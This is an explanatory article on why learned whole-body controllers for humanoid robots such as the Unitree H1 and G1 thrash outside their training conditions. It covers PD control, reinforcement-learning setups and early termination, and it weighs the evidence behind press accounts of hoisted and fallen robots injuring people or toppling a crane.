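# Why learned whole-body robot controllers thrash in states they were not trained for

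## How a learned controller moves a humanoid robot

A video posted in July 2025 shows a Unitree H1, a 47-kilogram humanoid robot, flailing its limbs while hanging from a crane until the whole apparatus crashes to the ground. Ngo (2025) reported the case in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* and noted that nobody had independently verified the clip.

A humanoid robot has a trunk, two legs and two arms, with an electric motor at each main joint. A program must send each motor instructions many times a second. Engineers used to write that program around an explicit mathematical model of the robot, with an optimizer that tracked movements planned in advance. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Booster Gym*, their paper on a free training package for the Booster T1 humanoid, that such methods need extensive tuning and often do poorly when something disturbs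 the robot or the model is inaccurate. Many laboratories now instead use a neural network, called a policy. An algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error in a physics simulator until the simulated robot walks and keeps its balance, and engineers then copy the policy onto the physical robot. A policy that commands the legs, waist and arms together is called a whole-body controller.

### The control loop

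Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation*, trained a policy for a humanoid with 29 joints, and most of its design is close to standard. Fifty times a second, the policy takes in 98 numbers. Three give the trunk's rotation rate, which a gyroscope measures. Three more give the direction of gravity relative to the trunk. When the robot is upright, gravity points straight down through its body, and when it leans, part of gravity lies along the trunk's forward or sideways axis. Another 58 numbers give the angle and speed of each joint, and 29 are the network's own output from the previous step. The remaining five are the commanded forward, sideways and turning speeds and a two-number clock that sets the rhythm of the gait. The joint, tilt and rotation readings make up the robot's proprioception, its sensing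 of its own body without cameras.

Other laboratories use nearly the same list. An appendix to Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HAFO*, a controller designed to withstand strong outside forces on the 29-joint Unitree G1, sets out 111 values:

| Input | Values | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation rate of the base (the robot's central body) | 3 | gyroscope |
| Direction of gravity, seen from the base | 3 | inertial sensor |
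| Joint angles | 29 | joint sensors |
| Joint speeds | 29 | joint sensors |
| Previous output | 29 | the controller's own last step |
| Command | 18 | operator: three speeds, a stand-or-walk signal, 14 target angles for the arms |

HAFO splits the work between two cooperating policies, one for the legs and waist and one for the arms. The count for the whole body is 111.

The policy of Li, Wu and colleagues is a small network, with three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units and roughly 220,000 adjustable weights. *HWC-Loco* (2025) describes policy files of under 3 megabytes that run 100 times a second on the H1's onboard computer. A plain network of this type has no memory. Its output depends only on the current list of inputs, and the only earlier information in that list is the network's previous output.

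The controller outputs 29 numbers, one per joint. Each number sets how far the joint's target angle is from its angle in a fixed default pose. Li, Wu and colleagues scale these offsets so that an output of 1 moves the target by half a radian, about 29 degrees.

The policy does not drive the motors itself. A second and much simpler program, the PD controller (for "proportional–derivative"), turns each target angle into a torque, the turning force that the motor applies:

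torque = stiffness × (target angle − measured angle) − damping × joint speed

The first term acts like a spring, pulling the joint towards its target with a force that grows with the distance. The second acts like a shock absorber, opposing the joint's motion. Engineers choose a constant stiffness and damping for each joint, and the policy does not normally change them. For the H1's hip, *HWC-Loco* gives a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian, a damping of 5, and a torque limit of 170 newton-metres. A resting hip that is 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) from its target therefore receives 20 newton-metres. If the hip is already swinging towards the target at 4 radians a second, the damping term subtracts 20 and the motor applies no torque. At an error of 0.85 radian (49 degrees), a resting hip receives the full 170. Beyond that error, the torque stays at its maximum, a condition called torque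 saturation.

A joint that carries a load settles short of its target, because the spring term produces torque only when the joint is away from its target. To get 60 newton-metres from a stationary knee with a stiffness of 300, the policy must set a target 0.2 radian beyond the knee's actual angle. The target angles for a weight-bearing leg therefore work more like force commands than a description of its posture.

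The size of the policy's commands depends on how its output is scaled. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) sets the scale for each joint at a quarter of the motor's maximum torque divided by the joint's stiffness, and presents this as a way to make the commands respect the torque limits. Under the PD formula, an output of 1 then commands a quarter of the maximum torque from a joint at rest in its default pose, and an output of 4 commands all of it. The scaling keeps torques moderate as long as the network's outputs are moderate, but it does not limit those outputs.

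Setting the stiffness to zero in the same formula leaves only the damping term, so the motor resists motion without driving the robot toward any posture. This is called damping mode, and the makers of these robots rely on it.

The policy usually updates 50 times a second, though *HWC-Loco* uses 100. The PD controller runs faster, at 200 times a second on the G1 in *SENTINEL* (2025), 500 on the same robot in *InterMimicGen* (2026), and 1000 on the Fourier GR1 humanoid in *HiLo* (2025). With a policy at 50 updates a second and a PD controller at 1000, each target angle stays fixed for 20 milliseconds while the PD controller recomputes the torque 20 times from fresh joint readings. The policy cannot change the target until its next update.

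Wang and colleagues prefer this division of labour to a policy that outputs torques directly, because the fast inner loop makes the physical robot more stable. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATA*, a torque-based controller for four-legged robots, agree that policies that output target angles are simple and easy to train, but argue that they overreact to the unexpected. If a leg gets stuck, they say, the controller may keep forcing it towards the commanded angle with very high torque. They give this as a reason for building their own system, but do not measure how often it happens. The PD formula supports their basic point, since a joint that cannot move keeps its error, and the error keeps producing torque.

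### What the policy does not measure

None of the input lists above includes foot contact with the ground, the trunk's height, or its linear velocity (how fast it travels, as distinct from how fast it rotates). Walking depends on all three, and the simulator provides their exact values. Wang and colleagues feed the trunk's speed, height and mass, along with the force of any push, to a second network that exists only during training. The policy that runs on the T1 receives none of these. *StyleLoco* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2025) first trains a controller for the H1 with access to the trunk's speed and foot contact forces, then trains a second controller to reproduce the first one's behaviour from readings the physical robot can supply. The second controller receives no trunk speed, contact forces or height.

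Some designers fill part of the gap. *SATA* includes a separate network that estimates the trunk's speed from a short history of joint and inertial readings. The deployed controller in *StyleLoco* receives data from several past moments at once, whereas a plain policy receives only current data. These methods produce estimates, which are reliable only in conditions similar to those in training.

A policy without such aids can still get some information about ground contact. Its inputs include its previous output, which sets the last target angle, and the joint's current angle and speed. The PD formula gives the motor's torque from these values. A knee that sags well short of its target is probably bearing weight, and one that snaps straight to its target probably is not. This is an inference from the formula, and it doesn't show how much a given trained network uses this information. A gait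 clock, if the policy has one, doesn't help, because it marks which foot should be on the ground whether or not the foot is there.

### Training in simulation

Reinforcement learning trains these policies by adjusting the controller to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Li, Wu and colleagues run 4,096 simulated robots in parallel on graphics processors. The simulator computes the physics 200 times per simulated second, and the policy acts on every fourth step, which matches the 50 decisions a second it makes on the real robot. Each run lasts at most 20 seconds, or 1,000 decisions, and then the robot starts again. Wang and colleagues also end a run when the robot's base drops too low or moves too fast, a rule called early termination.

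At every decision, the simulator computes a reward by adding up many terms. The main one is for following the command. In the plain version that Li, Wu and colleagues train for comparison, the term for speed is 2 × exp(−error²/0.25), where the error is the difference between commanded and actual speed in metres per second. A robot that matches the command exactly earns 2, and one that is off by half a metre per second earns about 0.74. Their full version replaces this term with a reward for following the path that a mathematical planner predicts for the body. After training, the controller runs without the planner.

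The reward table in *Booster Gym* shows the terms that usually accompany the reward for speed. The robot receives a small bonus for every step it survives. It loses reward for a tilted trunk, a trunk at the wrong height, torque, power, fast joint motion, collisions, and feet that slide while they should be standing. The penalty on jerky commands is the squared change in the output from one step to the next, with a weight of 1. If all 12 leg joints of the T1 shift their targets by 0.1 radian in a single step, the penalty is 0.12, compared with a maximum reward of 1 for perfect forward speed. A trained robot moves smoothly largely because the network learned to under training conditions with terms like this one, and nothing in the deployed network enforces smoothness.

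The commands vary during training too. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) draws a new target speed every 10 seconds and sets it to zero a fifth of the time, so that the robot learns to both stand and walk. The simulator also pushes the robots at random and varies their mass, their motor gains and the friction of the floor. Engineers vary these physical parameters, a technique called domain randomization, so that the policy will tolerate a real robot that differs somewhat from the simulated one.

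Most of these works adjust the network with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO. The policy's output during training is partly random, so the simulated robots keep trying slightly different actions. After a short stretch (24 decisions per robot in the settings for HAFO) the algorithm asks, for every action taken, whether more or less reward followed than expected. The expectation comes from the critic, the second network mentioned above, which learns to predict future reward and may see everything that the simulator knows. The difference between outcome and expectation is the advantage, A. PPO then changes the policy's weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. A big change on the strength of one noisy batch could ruin a policy that already works, so PPO limits the step. If r is the probability of an action under the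 changed policy divided by its probability under the old one, the algorithm maximizes the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds r between the two bounds. With ε at 0.2, the value in HAFO, a good action gains nothing further in that round once its probability has risen by 20 percent. The robots then gather a fresh batch with the new policy, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

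During training, a reward counts for less the later it comes. *SafeGuard ASF* (Canh, Viet and colleagues, 2026) trains a G1 for factory patrols, with the same number of simulated robots and the same layer sizes as Li, Wu and colleagues. It multiplies a reward by 0.99 for each control step of delay. At 50 steps a second, a reward two seconds ahead counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The policy therefore learns to look ahead a few seconds at most, which is enough to place the next footsteps and avoid a fall.

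A controller gets far more practice in training than a physical robot normally could. NVIDIA's *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* describes a walking policy for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, that trained for about four hours on one graphics card at about 90,000 steps a second. That comes to about 1.3 billion steps, or ten months of continuous walking if each step represents a fiftieth of a second. Newer algorithms need less time. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* describes two that train humanoids faster than PPO does. Whatever the algorithm, engineers usually freeze the policy's weights before putting it on the robot, so it doesn't learn from anything it encounters there.

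### Why a biped must balance, and what the hoist is for

A table stands without effort. A humanoid has what Dong and colleagues describe as a high centre of gravity and a small support base, and it stays up only while its controller keeps correcting it. The physics is compact enough to state. In the planner that Li, Wu and colleagues use during training, the momentum of the whole robot changes according to

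rate of change of momentum = mass × gravity + sum of the contact forces

The motor torques do not appear in this equation because they act between parts of the body and cannot by themselves move the robot as a whole. They move it by making the feet push on the floor, which pushes back. A second equation governs rotation, and in it the robot's total angular momentum changes only through twisting forces at the contacts and through contact forces whose lines of action miss its centre of mass. The robot can therefore balance only through forces at its feet or at whatever else is touching its surroundings.

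A standard approximation, which treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum, shows how little time it has to correct its balance. If the centre of mass is at height h and has drifted a small distance from its balance point above the feet, gravity accelerates it further away at g/h times that distance. For a centre of mass 0.9 metres up, the drift grows about 2.7-fold every 0.3 seconds. A drift of one centimetre becomes seven after 0.6 seconds and twenty after 0.9, by which time the robot has to step or fall. A policy that makes 50 decisions a second can act about 15 times in each 0.3-second interval, so training rewards quick reactions to small tilts.

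A humanoid without a working balance controller therefore needs something else to hold it up. MYBOTSHOP's *H2 User Manual*, a distributor's guide to Unitree's full-size H2, warns that the robot cannot actively keep its balance until it has entered its motion-control mode, and tells users to suspend or securely support it before switching it on. A hoist can provide this support, using a rope from a frame, gantry or crane hooked to the robot's shoulders. The robot is in the suspended state while it hangs with its feet off the ground.

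Unitree's *G1 User Manual* tells the operator to tie the rope to the robot's shoulder buckles, raise the robot until its feet leave the ground, and power it on. The operator then lowers it until its feet touch the ground, and only then presses the buttons that start the control program. The robot begins to step in place, and the operator releases the hook once its movement has settled. AgiBot's *Startup Guide* for the X2 humanoid recommends the same kind of start to people who program the robot themselves. Both makers also allow a start without a hoist, with the G1 in a chair and the X2 either in a chair or flat on its back.

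Laboratories often leave the rope on for longer. In the experiments for *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), the G1 stayed tied to a gantry while the policy ran, as a precaution against noisy input. A slack rope catches the robot if it falls and otherwise has little effect, but a taut one pulls on it. Dong and colleagues, whose controller is meant to start while the robot is hanging, report that this pull readily makes a robot unstable during the usual start-up routine. AgiBot tells users to make sure that the rope is slack and both feet are fully on the ground before they switch on the X2's self-balancing mode. In both AgiBot's guide and Unitree's, the person holding the remote control makes this check.

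## Reported cases of hanging and fallen robots thrashing

Four clips that spread online between May 2025 and August 2026 show humanoids thrashing, two on a hoist and two on the ground. The public evidence for each case is a short video and what people said about it afterwards. No maker appears to have confirmed an explanation for any of them.

By most accounts, both hanging robots were Unitree H1s. Unitree lists the 47-kilogram H1 at about 180 centimetres tall. Its joint motors reach a peak torque of 360 newton-metres, according to New Atlas, a technology magazine. Half a metre from the joint, that torque produces a force of 720 newtons, roughly the weight of a 73-kilogram person. Even the lower hip torque limit in *HWC-Loco* would produce 340 newtons at the same distance. In both clips, people are standing close to the robot when it starts to move.

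### A robot on a crane, May 2025

The first clip, which had been circulating on X since 4 May 2025 according to Notebookcheck, shows a robot hanging from a crane with two men nearby. *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* (Ngo, 2025) describes the robot suddenly flailing its arms and legs, knocking over equipment and forcing the men back, until one of them regains control by adjusting the support structure. Nobody was hurt.

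The basic facts about the video are second-hand. Ngo identified the robot as an H1 based on "multiple reports". TechSpot called the video undated and said only that the robot resembled the H1. The German technology site heise online, in *Malfunction*, placed the scene in a Chinese factory but said nobody knew which one.

The tether explanation came from the YouTube channel Chris Wabs. New Atlas repeated it with reservations in the article *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* On this account, a line held the robot by the head when the men switched it on, and the line upset its balance and sense of orientation, so the robot made the large corrective movements it would make in a fall. New Atlas' reporter also suggested that the men might have run a program that did not execute as expected. He had asked Unitree for an explanation but had not yet received one.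 The writer at heise online thought a coding error was the probable cause.

None of these people claimed to have been there. Chris Wabs also described the setting as a public event where Unitree was about to demonstrate the H1, while Ngo, TechSpot and heise online all described a factory, which is a reason to treat the rest of his account as a guess. His explanation of the tilt reading is also doubtful, because a line at the head tends to hold the trunk upright, so the reading may well have looked normal until the robot began to move. His broader idea, that the line disturbed the controller, doesn't depend on the tilt reading, and Dong and colleagues report the same kind of trouble from a taut rope during an ordinary start.

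This clip may not show a robot thrashing because its feet were off the floor. TechSpot described the robot as walking forward while it flailed, which suggests that its feet were touching the ground. The end of the episode is a bigger problem for that explanation. According to Boing Boing (2025), one of the workers pulled the crane back, and the robot stopped moving once it hung in the air. If lifting the robot stopped it, the lack of floor contact cannot have caused the thrashing. But heise online reported that one engineer repositioned the hoist, which had slipped, and switched the robot off, so the robot may have stopped because it lost power. The written accounts don't make clear whether it stopped moving before it was switched off.

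Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes what looks like the same scene, though it gives no date or model and puts the robot in a laboratory. In its account, the technicians enter a command, nothing happens for a few seconds, and then the robot raises its arms and begins to flail. The delay would fit a program that ran incorrectly, but it would fit the tether explanation equally well, because a balance controller has to start before a rope can disrupt it.

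### REK's "DeREK", July 2025

The H1 that brought down its own crane belonged to REK, which stages robot fights and is developing a way for people to pilot the robots through virtual-reality headsets. In the clip, the robot knocks over equipment and sends boxes across the room before the crane falls, narrowly missing the technicians. Cix Liv, who calls himself REK's "chief robot fighter", then asks what the others had run.

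Liv posted the video on X and later gave a cause, which Ngo quotes: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." Liv called it human error and advised others not to do it.

Liv's account is much better evidence than anything available for the May clip, because he was in the room, the robot was his company's, and his explanation blames his own team. It is also specific enough to check. He describes a start in the opposite order to the one in Unitree's manual for the smaller G1. His question in the video suggests that he did not know at first which program was running, so he must have worked out the cause afterwards or heard it from a colleague. He didn't say whose policy it was, how it was trained, or whether anyone had run it successfully with the robot on the ground.

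Ngo reported that some people suspected the unverified clip was a publicity stunt, and *How a humanoid robot had a meltdown during lab testing session*, in Dynamic Business, also left that question open. Liv had asked viewers to make the clip go viral so that he could pay for repairs, and a company that sells robot fights gains from a video of a robot losing control. Even if REK's staff started the policy in the air on purpose, the video would still show what that policy does to a hanging H1. The clip would lose its value as evidence only if somebody had scripted the flailing or faked the footage.

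Dynamic Business wrote that the lack of ground contact appeared to have confused the balance system and sent it into a feedback loop. This goes beyond what Liv said, which was that the robot's feet were off the ground, with no description of what happened inside the controller. The same article concluded that the incident appeared to be a programming error and not a fundamental problem with the robot or its AI. That is hard to reconcile with Liv's account of people starting a controller in the wrong situation, because a controller can do that much damage without containing a bug.

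### A G1 that fell in front of a crowd, February 2026

In the third case, Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes a Unitree G1 that loses its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who appears to be its operator grabs it to stop it from tipping over. As it hits the ground, it throws its limbs in all directions, and its foot hits him in the nose. Later in the video he is squatting on the ground, bleeding. The G1 weighs 35 kilograms, according to Infobae, which makes it much lighter than the H1.

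Eren Chen shared the footage on 18 February 2026 in an X post that Landymore embeds, so the fall happened on or before that day.

The explanation also comes from Chen, who wrote that with existing reinforcement-learning policies Unitree's robot "is trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall", and that the kick was part of a recovery attempt. He also mentioned a possible fracture and urged Unitree to treat it as a high-priority safety issue. Landymore says that Chen claims to work for Booster Robotics, which makes the T1 humanoid and competes with Unitree. If so, he probably understands how companies train such robots, but he also has a commercial interest in a rival's safety problem. He offered no evidence about the program this G1 was running.

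At least two programs could have produced the kick. The robot may have switched to a get-up controller, as Chen believes, or its performance controller may have kept running after the fall and commanded movements meant for a standing robot. It is hard to tell from a few seconds of video whether a movement is a clumsy attempt to stand or the output of a balance controller running on a fallen robot. The operator's grab makes the cause harder to identify, since it applied an outside force to the robot just before it fell.

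Landymore found Chen's idea plausible because in other videos of falling G1s the robots "often — but not always" thrash. He gave no count, and people are more likely to post a video of a robot thrashing after a fall than of one lying still. If G1s sometimes fall without thrashing, falling alone is not enough to cause it, and thrashing probably also depends on the program running at the time or on how the robot lands.

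### A robot on its back in Beijing, August 2026

At the World Robot Conference in Beijing, held from 19 to 23 August 2026, a visitor filmed a humanoid robot that had collapsed at a stand and was rolling on the floor. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) took the story from the Chinese news portal Cnwest, which compared the robot to a child having a tantrum. The stand's staff tried to bring the robot under control but failed. RIA Novosti gave no cause.

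Other outlets linked the thrashing to a lost remote-control connection. According to NDTV, the connection "reportedly" failed, after which the robot toppled onto its back and began moving its arms and legs violently while engineers held it and struggled to power it down. NDTV embedded a post on X from 20 August that made the same claim, also with "reportedly". Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* cited unnamed reports for the lost connection. *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, says without qualification that the robot kept moving its legs after the remote stopped working.

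Three outlets in three countries repeat the claim that the remote was dead, but none of them traces it to a person at the stand, and none names or quotes the robot's maker. The claim may still be true. A dead remote would explain why the staff had so much trouble stopping the robot, but it would explain the thrashing less well. A humanoid's walking policy normally runs on the robot's own computer and continues when the remote is lost, so something else would have to account for the fall and for what the legs did afterwards. Many people saw this incident, but it has the weakest explanation of the four cases.

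### Kicks that may not be malfunctions

Other frightening clips probably belong in a different category. Infobae mentions a robot that had to leave a California restaurant early in 2026 after moving erratically at an event there. After a humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration in June 2026, engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended" (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*).

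A robot that performs a martial-arts routine correctly will kick whatever is in the way. Landymore mentions a G1 that kicked a man in the groin while imitating his movements, which a properly working imitation controller would also do if the man stood too close. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* describes a robot that kicked the remote out of its engineer's hands and, once he had regained control, finished with something like a martial-arts bow. Its developers had not announced a cause. The bow suggests that the routine was working at least by then, and nothing in the account suggests that the robot had lost its balance. These cases raise questions about how close people should stand, but they aren't evidence about controllers that thrash because they have left their training conditions.

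### How guesses become recorded causes

Reference sources have begun to present the guesses about the four clips as findings. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an online monitor of AI incidents with summaries marked as AI-generated. Its entry for the May 2025 clip, *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), says that the robot "unexpectedly attacked an engineer". It attributes the incident to a malfunction in the robot's "auto-correction system" and to badly tuned algorithms that were trying to rebalance the robot. No named engineer or company had said any of this in the press accounts above. The closest match is Chris Wabs' suggestion, but the entry leaves out his uncertainty. The monitor classes the event as an AI incident, not merely a hazard, because of the supposed malfunction.

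OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) attributes the thrashing in Beijing to "technical failures" and combines that case with robots that ran into barriers and broke at the waist. Fox News called the REK robot "DeREX" and placed it in a factory in China, apparently confusing it with the robot in the May clip. Someone counting incidents from databases and press reports could easily count the same robot twice or record a conjecture as a confirmed cause.

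The manufacturers could correct the record but have said little. Unitree did not answer questions after its new H2-X humanoid fell during a kung fu demonstration in October 2026 and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

Nobody appears to have published joint logs or torque records for any of the four cases, and video is a poor substitute. An ordinary camera records 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds, while a typical policy changes its target angles every 20 milliseconds. Better footage would still show only where each joint is. Calculating torque with the PD formula also requires the target angle, which exists only in the robot's computer, so nobody can calculate the motor torque from a video. A fast-moving arm doesn't prove torque saturation, because an unloaded arm can swing quickly using a small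 fraction of its motor's available torque.

The clips show that humanoids of this size sometimes move violently on a hoist or on the floor, with enough force to injure a person or bring down a crane. They don't show how often this happens. As heise online observed, most malfunctions during development never reach the public, and no one has counted the hoisted starts that go smoothly. The explanations are hypotheses, and Liv's is the easiest to test. An engineer could run the same policy on an H1 with its feet on the floor and then in the air, recording target angle, measured angle and torque at every joint.

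## Which states a controller meets in training

REK attributed its crane accident to a policy running while the robot's feet were off the ground. That explains the thrashing only if the policy had never trained in the air, which depends on how the engineers set up the simulation.

### What counts as training data for a controller

A network that sorts photographs learns from a fixed collection of pictures, and its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A controller's output does affect its next input. At every step the policy π turns an observation o into an action a, and the simulator works out the robot's next state from its present state s and that action:

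a = π(o)

next s = f(s, a)

The function f describes the physics of the robot's masses, its motors and whatever it touches. The observation o contains only part of the state s. Training examples accumulate as thousands of simulated robots act and the simulator computes what happens next, so there is no dataset written in advance.

A controller's training distribution includes the states that the simulated robots passed through and how the simulated body responded to the policy's actions in them. A robot is out-of-distribution when either its state or its response to the policy's actions has no counterpart in training.

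A robot lying on its back gives its policy an unfamiliar observation. When the robot is upright, its three gravity inputs are roughly (0, 0, −1). If it never leans more than 10 degrees while walking in training, the third input stays between −1 and −0.985. When the robot lies on its back, that input is close to 0.

A robot can also respond in an unfamiliar way while its sensor readings look ordinary, because the dynamics f have changed. *Olympus* (2025) describes a four-legged jumping robot for planetary exploration, whose policy turns the body in flight. The engineers tested it by hanging the robot from a rod or a rope, so the hip motors had to hold the legs up against gravity, a load missing from the policy's training. The same target angle then produced a different movement, even if the joint angles looked normal. The paper names this load as a possible cause of worse performance.

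The operator can cause a third problem by sending an unfamiliar command. Canh and colleagues trained their G1 policy on speeds up to 2 metres a second. A command for 3 would put one input outside the trained range even if the robot were standing normally on the floor. The remote's software can prevent this by capping the speed, but a cap doesn't help when a speed within the range no longer has a clear meaning. Zhuang and Zhao (2025) point out in *Embrace Collisions* that velocity commands become ambiguous once the trunk tilts or rolls a long way. If a program measures speed along the robot's own axes, "forward" for a humanoid on its back is towards the ceiling.

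A program that compares each input with its usual range would flag the robot on its back and the excessive speed, but it could miss the changed load on the hips.

### Where a training run starts and what disturbs it

Most walking policies start every simulated run on their feet. Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, trained a policy in simulation for the ZERITH Z1 humanoid to cross stairs, boxes and flat ground, and they published the ranges from which the simulator draws each start:

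| Starting condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position | within 0.5 m of the centre, on each axis |
| Heading (yaw) | any direction |
| Forward or sideways tilt | not varied |
| Speed of the body | −0.5 to 0.5 m/s |
| Rotation rate of the body | −0.5 to 0.5 rad/s |
| Joint angles | scaled by 0.5 to 1.5 |

The heading varies through a full circle. This changes the depth camera's view but not the tilt inputs, because the gravity reading is the same whichever way the robot faces. Each run begins with the trunk upright, and the rotation rate of 0.5 radians a second would tilt it by about 3 degrees in a tenth of a second. If the joint scale multiplies the default pose, as its name suggests, a knee with a default angle of 0.3 radians starts between 0.15 and 0.45, and a joint with a default angle of zero always starts at zero.

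Some other training setups use narrower ranges than these. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts each run in a half-sitting posture in which the robot can stay upright unaided, with a small amount of random noise added to the joints. The *legged robot config* documentation page for LeggedGym-Ex, a free training package, lists default starts with no speed, no rotation and no random tilt, so robots trained with those defaults always start upright and motionless.

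The robots then move away from these starting states, partly through their own mistakes and partly because the simulator disturbs them. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with a method that many later projects copied. Every 10 seconds the simulator abruptly changes the robot's velocity by up to 1 metre a second forwards or backwards and up to 1 metre a second sideways. The terrain includes slopes of up to 25 degrees and steps 5 to 20 centimetres high. A robot that crosses its patch of ground moves on to a harder one, and a robot that covers less than half the distance its commanded speed required moves back to an easier one.

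All of this widens the training distribution. A policy that has trained on stairs has dealt with feet that land early or late and with a trunk that briefly pitches forward. But all of these terrains have a floor, and the pushes are much weaker than the pull of a hoist. Canh and colleagues push their simulated G1 with up to 50 newtons, while a rope that carries a G1's whole weight pulls upward continuously with about 340 newtons.

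A policy trained to run has been in the air during training, but only for a fraction of a second at a time, with the whole body in free fall and about to land. Hanging is different because the robot isn't falling, its legs pull down on its hips, and its feet can stay off the ground for minutes.

Engineers can include hanging in the training distribution. *SwingBot* (2026) trains a humanoid to swing hand over hand. When a simulated robot completes a swing, the program stores its final joint angles, joint speeds and body motion, and later runs for the other hand can start from that state. The policy therefore practises from states that a real swing would produce. Standing on a floor might well be outside this robot's training distribution.

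Policies that learn by imitating people are similarly limited by the recordings they train on. Zhuang and Zhao counted postures in AMASS, a large public collection of human motion capture, and found that most recordings show people standing, with the base of the body more than 0.4 metres above the ground. They built a separate dataset of extreme movements because AMASS contained so little sitting, lying or rolling.

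### Ending the run when the robot falls

Early termination, the rule that ends a run as soon as the robot has fallen, removes most of the remaining states. Zhuang and Zhao cite six earlier humanoid papers that end a run when the trunk tilts too far or drops too low. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* ends a run when the root of the body is less than 60 centimetres above the lowest point of contact between foot and floor, or when the robot hits itself, "to avoid exploration in irrecoverable states". In Rudin and colleagues' setup, the robot loses some reward if a knee touches the ground, but if the trunk touches the ground, that counts as a crash and the run restarts.

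Restarting robots when they fall saves a lot of computing. An untrained humanoid policy falls within about a second, so if each run continued to its 20-second limit, roughly 95 percent of the early data would come from robots on the floor. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy recorded human movements, describes such data as dominated by a character "struggling on the ground in vain", so that the network uses much of its capacity to model those states. Restarts fill the batch with data from upright robots, which the algorithm can use to learn something about walking.

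Early termination also works as a punishment. A robot that falls collects no more reward in that run, so the algorithm learns to avoid whatever led to the fall. This requires the program to distinguish a fall from a run that reaches its time limit. Rudin and colleagues add the critic network's estimate of the reward the robot would have gone on to earn when a run reaches its time limit, but not when it ends in a fall. Some designers add a direct penalty. Dong and colleagues give termination a weight of −350, while the largest weight on any ordinary reward in their table is 6. Ordinary rewards recur at every step, however, so a robot that falls early also loses everything it would have earned afterwards.

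*DeepMimic* compared the same characters trained with and without early termination, scoring how closely they followed the recorded movement on a scale from 0 to 1. Without early termination, the backflip score fell from 0.791 to 0.379, the sideflip from 0.823 to 0.355 and the spinning kick from 0.848 to 0.358. Some characters learned to lie on the floor and mime the movement there. Walking hardly changed, scoring 0.980 with early termination and 0.974 without it. Most of these scores come from a single training run each, although the researchers report consistent behaviour across repeats.

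The result for walking suggests that a designer could let fallen robots continue without giving up a good final gait. The support is weak because the characters copied a recorded walk and started their runs at random points along it, which made the task easier than following speed commands from a standing start. The result also covers only the quality of the final gait, and an engineer may care more about how long training takes. Policies for falling and getting up can be trained without ending runs at a fall. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, runs start with the motors off and continue after the robot hits the ground.

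The training data for an ordinary walking policy therefore contains almost no fallen states. The simulator records the beginning of a fall, from the first stumble until the robot crosses the limit. Even those moments become rarer as training goes on, because PPO discards each batch after using it, and later batches come from robots that seldom fall. Networks can also forget skills they are no longer trained on. Rudin and colleagues send robots that have mastered the hardest terrain back to random levels partly to prevent this. A policy that fell thousands of times in its first minutes of training may keep little of what it learned from those falls.

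### What the network outputs outside its data

A policy outputs 29 target angles at every control step, whether or not the observation resembles anything from training. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs for states that the robots visited. The same weights also determine the outputs for every other state, but those outputs were never evaluated with a reward.

The shape of this by-product depends on the units inside the network. A common unit, the ReLU, passes a positive input on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network of such units consists of flat pieces joined at creases, so along any straight path its output must eventually become a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, wanted to know how soon this happens. They considered a point that moves away from the origin in a fixed direction v, so that its position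 after a distance t is tv. As t grows, the network's output f satisfies

f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β × h

where h is a further step in the same direction and β is a constant that depends on the direction and on the training data. Each additional step changes the output by the same amount, and the deviation from this pattern shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers networks with two layers that are infinitely wide and that train on squared error in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the researchers found that the output became almost perfectly linear soon after leaving the data.

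An input twice as far out can thus push the output about twice as far from its usual range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy's output for the hip rises by 1 for every 5 radians a second that a joint moves above its trained speeds. At 20 radians a second above them, the output has risen by 4, enough to command full torque from a resting joint under the scaling in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation*. The constant β can be close to zero or negative, so the theorem doesn't imply that every unfamiliar input makes a robot move violently.

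Extrapolating in a straight line is accurate only if the correct output is itself linear. Even then, Xu and colleagues show that the training data must spread in all directions. When they held one input constant during training, the errors outside the data became much larger. The vertical part of a robot's gravity reading is a similar input. It barely moves from −1 while the robot walks, so it adds an almost fixed offset, and training on walking barely constrains its weights. When the robot lies down, the input changes to 0 and the offset changes by an amount that training did not test.

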